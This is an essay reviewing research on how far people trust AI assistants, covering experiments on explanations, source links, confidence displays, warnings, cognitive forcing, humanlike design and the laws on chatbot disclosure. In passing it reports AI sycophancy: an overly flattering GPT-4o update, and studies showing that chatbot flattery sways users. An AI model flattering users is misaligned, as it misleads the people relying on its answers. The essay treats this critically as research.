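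Suppose a doctor would get 65 per cent of these questions right on her own and could not tell which of a model's answers were wrong. She would score about 10 percentage points higher by relying on herself than by following Mistral Large 2, but about 12 points lower than by following GPT-5.

Better performance can restore trust only if people see it, and users who have given up on chatbots are especially likely to miss it. A person who relies on a bad assistant may eventually find out when its mistakes harm her, but a person who avoids a good one never sees the answers she would have received. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when algorithms make mistakes, especially on tasks that people consider easy. Someone who saw an early chatbot fail at simple arithmetic might therefore dismiss its successors' medical advice for years.

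These scores show how wrong an old opinion could be, but they don't measure how many people hold one. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has declined, which suggests that many people have revised their opinions. An old opinion can also be too high, because updates can make an assistant worse, as happened with OpenAI's excessively flattering version of GPT-4o.

### When rejecting a more accurate adviser is rational

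Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Imagine that the woman on warfarin could ask either a chatbot or a very cautious leaflet about 1,000 combinations of medicines:

| | Chatbot | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 970 | 900 |
| **Safe combinations called dangerous** | 20 | 100 |
| **Dangerous combinations called safe** | 10 | 0 |

Let the cost of needlessly avoiding a safe medicine be 1, which might represent an untreated headache. Let the cost of taking a dangerous combination be *C*. The total costs are then:

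chatbot: 20 + 10*C*

leaflet: 100

Following the chatbot does more harm than following the leaflet whenever *C* is greater than 8. If a dangerous combination is on average 100 times as bad as an untreated headache, following the chatbot is as bad as 1,020 untreated headaches, and following the leaflet is as bad as 100. She should then prefer the leaflet, although it makes more than three times as many mistakes.

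This is a good reason to doubt a chatbot that tells her a combination is safe, but not to ignore a warning, because the worst likely result of following a mistaken one is a headache.

The argument also does not justify participants' distrust of the model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The participants had no rare disaster to fear. They lost money when they missed a target, and the model missed less often than they did.

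Another defence of caution is that users often cannot tell which answers are wrong. This matters if they can easily ask someone who knows, as the woman can by ringing a pharmacist. But if they have to choose between the assistant's answer and their own, they should follow whichever would lead to less harm on average.

The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had one clue to which of the assistant's answers were wrong, which was whether its sources seemed to support them. This clue helped only some of the time. Physicians who had answered wrongly rejected the assistant's correction in 33 of the 50 cases where it seemed to lack support. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the assistant.

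The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer from the assistant, but this would not necessarily be the right policy in a clinic, where one missed cancer could outweigh many needless tests. They also received no feedback on whether the assistant's answers were right, so they did not know how often it was wrong or how serious its mistakes were. They needed that information to work out how much caution was reasonable.

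## What brings trust into line with reliability?

A remedy for overtrust can do harm if it makes people reject good advice. Suppose a warning makes users ten percentage points less likely to follow any answer, right or wrong. If the assistant is right 90 times out of 100, the warning stops them from following, on average, one wrong answer and nine right ones. A good remedy has to make people less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to follow right advice. Several experiments have measured both effects, although most used AI models from 2024.

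### Explanations

An explanation gives the user reasons to inspect, so a bad reason ought to expose a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 Americans, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

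| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **Links** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **Explanation and links** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, so they fail the test. (The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.)

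Explanations did help people reject wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make the share roughly half. People agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and a model that writes more consistently would give users fewer such clues.

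*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than working it out. Without some knowledge of pharmacology, an account of how warfarin interacts with ibuprofen is much harder to check than the arithmetic in a restaurant bill.

Showing an AI model's step-by-step reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in the reasoning, and people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Changing the type of explanation may not help either, since *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that it affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

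A more recent experiment shows that better results do not always mean better judgement. Mishra and colleagues gave some used-car buyers only the assistant's verdict on a price. Others also saw explanations and its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The extra information made buyers more likely to follow right advice (77.4 per cent, up from 67.8) but less likely to reject wrong advice (35.4 per cent, down from 43.8).

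Because the advice was right 75 per cent of the time, those rates imply that overall accuracy rose from about 62 to 67 per cent. Had the advice been right only half the time, accuracy would have stayed at about 56 per cent, because people had become more willing to follow the assistant but no better at spotting its mistakes.

The buyers were especially likely to follow the advice when they could see that the two separate verdicts agreed. The researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Outside the laboratory, agreement between two kinds of evidence is often a sign of accuracy, so the buyers' mistake was understandable.

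### Links to sources

Links make an answer easier to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points without reducing agreement with right ones, so they brought trust closer into line with reliability. Adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of the benefit, perhaps because people who had read a satisfying explanation felt less need to look further.

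With links, people spent about 11 seconds longer on a question when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, probably because some of them were sorting out a conflict between the answer and the web page. They also liked answers with links better. Right answers without an explanation scored 4.90 out of 7 for being something a person could act on if they included links, and 2.56 if they didn't.

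The benefit depended on the minority of participants who opened links, since 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but did not open them. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and they still answered wrongly most of the time.

Links would probably work less well in ordinary use than in Kim and colleagues' study, because the researchers checked that theirs were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's citations sometimes are not. Twenty-nine participants said they had rejected answers for lacking links. Rejecting them makes sense only if answers without links are more likely to be wrong, and it wouldn't help with an assistant that attaches links to everything. When Yazan and colleagues let people search freely, hardly anyone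 used the chatbot's own links.

### Displayed confidence

Users most need to know which answers to doubt, and an accurate display of confidence would show them. Steyvers and colleagues showed that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the confidence expressed in a model's wording matches its internal probabilities. It is less certain whether this changes what people do.

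Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer they saw advice written by GPT-4o and could change their minds. The advice came in four forms:

- **Plain advice** recommended an answer and explained it.
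- **The disclaimer** added a sentence telling users to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- **Highlighting** marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **The unstated answer** argued for an answer without naming it, so that users had to work it out.

These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

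| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 66% | 56% |
| **Disclaimer** | 71% | 44% |
| **Highlighting** | 52% | 38% |
| **Unstated answer** | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced the following of wrong advice by 18 points, but it also seems to have reduced the following of right advice by 14, although the second drop could be due to chance. If both effects are real, the value of highlighting depends on how good the assistant is. Let *p* be the proportion of disagreements in which the assistant is right. Highlighting then improves people's decisions about whether to follow it only if:

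18(1 − *p*) > 14*p*

This holds when *p* is below about 0.56. A remedy that makes people generally warier may therefore help while a chatbot is unreliable but do harm once it improves.

Part of the problem is that the colours reflect how probable each word is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. A model may give similar probabilities to "big" and "large" without being uncertain about the fact, or give high probability to every word of a false claim. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. Their confidence also tended to rise more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones.

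An assistant can express doubt more drastically by withholding its advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions and an assistant that either always advised them or sometimes gave no advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received when the assistant was selective, while other people tended to accept less. When the assistant always gave advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable grew less receptive over time, apparently because they found it tiring to keep weighing the advice against their own opinions.

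Selective advice may therefore reduce undertrust among confident users. The experiment could not test whether it also reduces overreliance, because all the advice was sound. The researchers also withheld advice at random, so users could not infer from a silence how hard the question was. Users could learn more from the silences of a real assistant that withheld advice when it was likely to be wrong, but some beginners would then get no help on the questions they found hardest.

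### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users choose which ones to check.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's notice about its own errors on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases and then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for a different diagnosis. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning had no detectable effect on how far students followed the advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on false answers from chatbots. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the trial does not show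 whether students should have been more cautious.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one study they cite, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI still influenced them as much as before. In Sundar and Maggie Liao's experiment, the button that let people check the answer lowered trust, but the warning icon did not.

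The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested is an apparent exception. On the logic questions, people who saw it followed wrong advice less often and right advice no less often, and they took hardly any extra time. It was the only one of the three remedies that significantly improved the balance between the two. But the evidence is thin, because the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and was one of 12 such comparisons across the two tasks. On the bean jars, the disclaimer did not clearly improve that balance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

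Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people learned what kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong, and became better at catching its errors in all three tasks. With a notice such as "This assistant often misses interactions when you list more than five medicines", the woman on warfarin would know when to ring a pharmacist. Developers would first need to find these error patterns, and would have to update the notice whenever the model changed.

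### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine decisions. An assistant might ask users for their own answer first, make them wait, or question them about its reasoning.

A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues made designs that force people to think popular among researchers who study AI advice. People making decisions about nutrition followed fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions with these designs than when the system only explained its suggestions. They also liked the most effective designs least. Later results have been less consistent. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and three designs of this kind all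 failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer pieces of AI work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the drafts contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

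The claim in the paper's abstract that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively is true only in comparison with the "what if" questions. People who answered questions about assumptions did not accept significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with none. The raw figures had favored the assumption questions, so the experiment does not firmly support forcing.

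Neither kind of question made the work feel significantly harder. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, but the group that answered them accepted more faulty drafts than any other group, so a company that chose between the two designs by asking users would probably have picked the worse one.

Most experiments on AI advice, including the one by Bo and colleagues, already ask people to answer before they see the advice. In that experiment, participants who saw plain advice still adopted more than half of the wrong recommendations that contradicted their initial answers, so answering first does not prevent overreliance. It may have other benefits. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a study in which writers who developed ideas alone before using a language model produced more original work than writers who had the model from the start.

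Forcing can also discourage people from using good advice. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, leaving the answer unstated reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the disclaimer did, but on the bean jars it also reduced the share of people who moved towards good advice from 91 to 67 per cent. To use the advice, people had to finish the calculation themselves, and many seem to have decided that it was not worth the trouble. People given the unstated answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, as people who saw it in plain form.

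Short pauses are a milder form of forcing. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research in which people skimmed when conversations with AI had too few brief interruptions and found them a burden when there were too many. The right amount probably depends on the stakes, since a ten-second wait is easier to justify before an answer about blood thinners than before a recipe.

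### Assistants that ask instead of advising

Some designers would go further and have the assistant give no advice at all. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) presents CASELy, a chatbot that helps university students reflect on difficult situations. A student reads about a realistic problem and writes a response. The chatbot then asks open questions, one at a time, based only on what the student has written. It is designed not to recommend or interpret anything, and its designers hope students will therefore see it as an aid to reflection and not as an authority.

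In the evaluation, three students had the conversation and a fourth did not. The three rated their experience at 1.50 on a standard questionnaire, and the fourth rated it at 0. Hassan and colleagues conclude that limiting what a chatbot does can produce appropriate reliance, but the study measured user experience, not reliance, and one person is not a meaningful comparison group.

Some of the students' comments even suggest the opposite of what the designers wanted. One said CASELy felt like "talking with someone real", which Hassan and colleagues count as evidence that users recognise the system's limits. CASELy is also less neutral than it seems in conversation, because it gives students a list of strengths, areas for improvement and suggested exercises before asking any questions.

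An assistant that only asks questions cannot lead anyone to follow wrong advice, but it also withholds right advice. That may suit a student deciding how to deal with a difficult classmate, since the student knows more about the situation than the chatbot does. It would not suit the woman with the headache, because she lacks a fact about warfarin that she cannot work out by reflecting.

Questions can also accompany advice instead of replacing it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people became better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI system's answer. The paper distinguishes these from clarifying questions, which an assistant asks before it answers to find out what the user wants. Clarifying questions address a different problem, which is that users may leave out relevant information. Bean and colleagues observed this when people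 gave chatbots only some of their symptoms. Clarifying questions could improve the advice, leaving users fewer wrong answers to follow, but they might also make the assistant seem more thorough than it is.

### Making assistants less humanlike

If humanlike design causes misplaced trust, removing it should reduce that trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that designers could remove or reduce cues such as typing indicators and text that appears word by word, depending on how people use the system. This would take developers little work, and few users would miss a typing indicator.

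Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, object to minimising humanlike features as a general policy. They treat these features as a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm and that someone has to manage. The same feature may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. They also note that people see human qualities even in machines that weren't designed to seem human, such as a sad face in a car's headlights. Díaz works at Google, which sells humanlike assistants, and helped conduct the ten-country study, which found that the effects of humanlike design differed between countries.

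Most of the evidence favours restricting some humanlike features rather than all of them. In that study, a name, a face and a chatty manner did not raise trust overall, so removing them would probably do little to stop people from following wrong advice. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots, which claimed to have had experiences, seemed more like friends but no more helpful. Banning such claims might therefore reduce misplaced moral trust without making chatbots much less useful, although people who enjoy a chatbot's companionship would lose something they value.

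The case for removing flattery is stronger than the case for removing friendliness, because Cheng and colleagues found flattery about as persuasive in a neutral tone as in a friendly one. An assistant with no name, face or emojis could still tell users they are right when they are wrong.

### Checking as a routine

The remedies so far try to make users suspicious at the right moments. Pyae argues that checking should not depend on suspicion. In this view, trust is a general attitude that changes slowly, while checking is a habit that doesn't require distrust, just as a careful accountant checks her own sums without thinking herself incompetent. Designers should therefore make checking easier instead of trying to build so much trust that users stop checking.

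Pyae's survey suggests that many regular users already see it this way. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when they had given it all the necessary information, but still always checked. When asked what they always verified, 68 per cent chose facts, 52 per cent numbers and 37 per cent creative ideas. Only 8.5 per cent said they rarely verified anything. In recorded conversations, however, people question answers far less often than these self-reports suggest.

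A good check helps a user find some of the wrong answers, which even well-calibrated trust does not reveal. An accurate check also passes the test for a remedy, because it lets the user reject wrong answers and keep right ones.

Routine checking takes time. Suppose that 2 of every 100 answers are wrong, and that a two-minute check catches 80 per cent of the errors but also leads the user to discard 1 per cent of the right answers. Checking all 100 takes 200 minutes, prevents 1.6 errors and loses about one right answer. That is roughly two hours of work for each error prevented, which would be worth spending on questions about blood thinners but not on film trivia. A sensible routine would therefore depend on the stakes, even if it does not depend on the user's distrust.

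The habit of checking can also become perfunctory, as it did for the testers of Anthropic's programming agent, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. As assistants improve, users will find fewer errors per hour of checking, and it will be harder to keep paying attention. Checks that software can perform, such as looking up whether a court case exists, do not depend on the user's attention.

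### What the law requires

Legislators have concentrated on telling people that they are talking to a machine, and on protecting users of companion chatbots. The table gives the main duties in four sets of rules:

| Rule | Main duties | Misplaced trust it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union: AI Act, Article 50** (adopted 2024, with this duty due to apply from August 2026) | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. | Believing that the assistant is a person |
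| **California: Senate Bill 243** (signed October 2025, in force from January 2026) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users known to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. | Believing that the companion is a person, and depending on it in a crisis |
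| **New York: companion law** (in force from November 2025) | Operators must tell all users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. They also need a procedure for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. | The same |
| **China: draft measures on humanlike interactive services** (published December 2025) | The draft required providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and respond to signs of emotional dependence. | Depending emotionally on the assistant |

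All four rules mainly concern moral trust and do little about performance trust. The woman with the headache knows she is using a chatbot, so a disclosure notice would not affect whether she believes its answer about ibuprofen.

Disclosure matters when people would otherwise be deceived. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, participants felt closer to AI partners than to human ones, but not when the AI was honestly labeled.

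The evidence that disclosure changes reliance is much weaker. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery still influenced people who thought an AI system had written it. In the ten-country study, most participants saw human qualities in a chatbot even though they knew it was a chatbot.

These experiments told people once, before a short conversation. A reminder after two or three hours differs because it also interrupts the user, and the pause might help even if she learns nothing from the reminder. It would reach only people who talk for hours at a stretch. Under New York's three-hour rule, someone who confides in a companion for twenty minutes every night could become deeply attached without ever seeing a second reminder.

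The duties to respond to suicidal thoughts require the operator to make the product safer for a user who trusts it too much, even if no one's attitude changes. How well they work depends on how reliably the chatbot recognises a crisis and whether the person accepts the help it suggests.

Liability works in a similar way. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. A company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to reduce them, which helps even the customers who never check its answers.

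Regulators can also act against companies that encourage too much trust. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually also advertises the product, and that the advertising can undo any caution the disclaimer creates.
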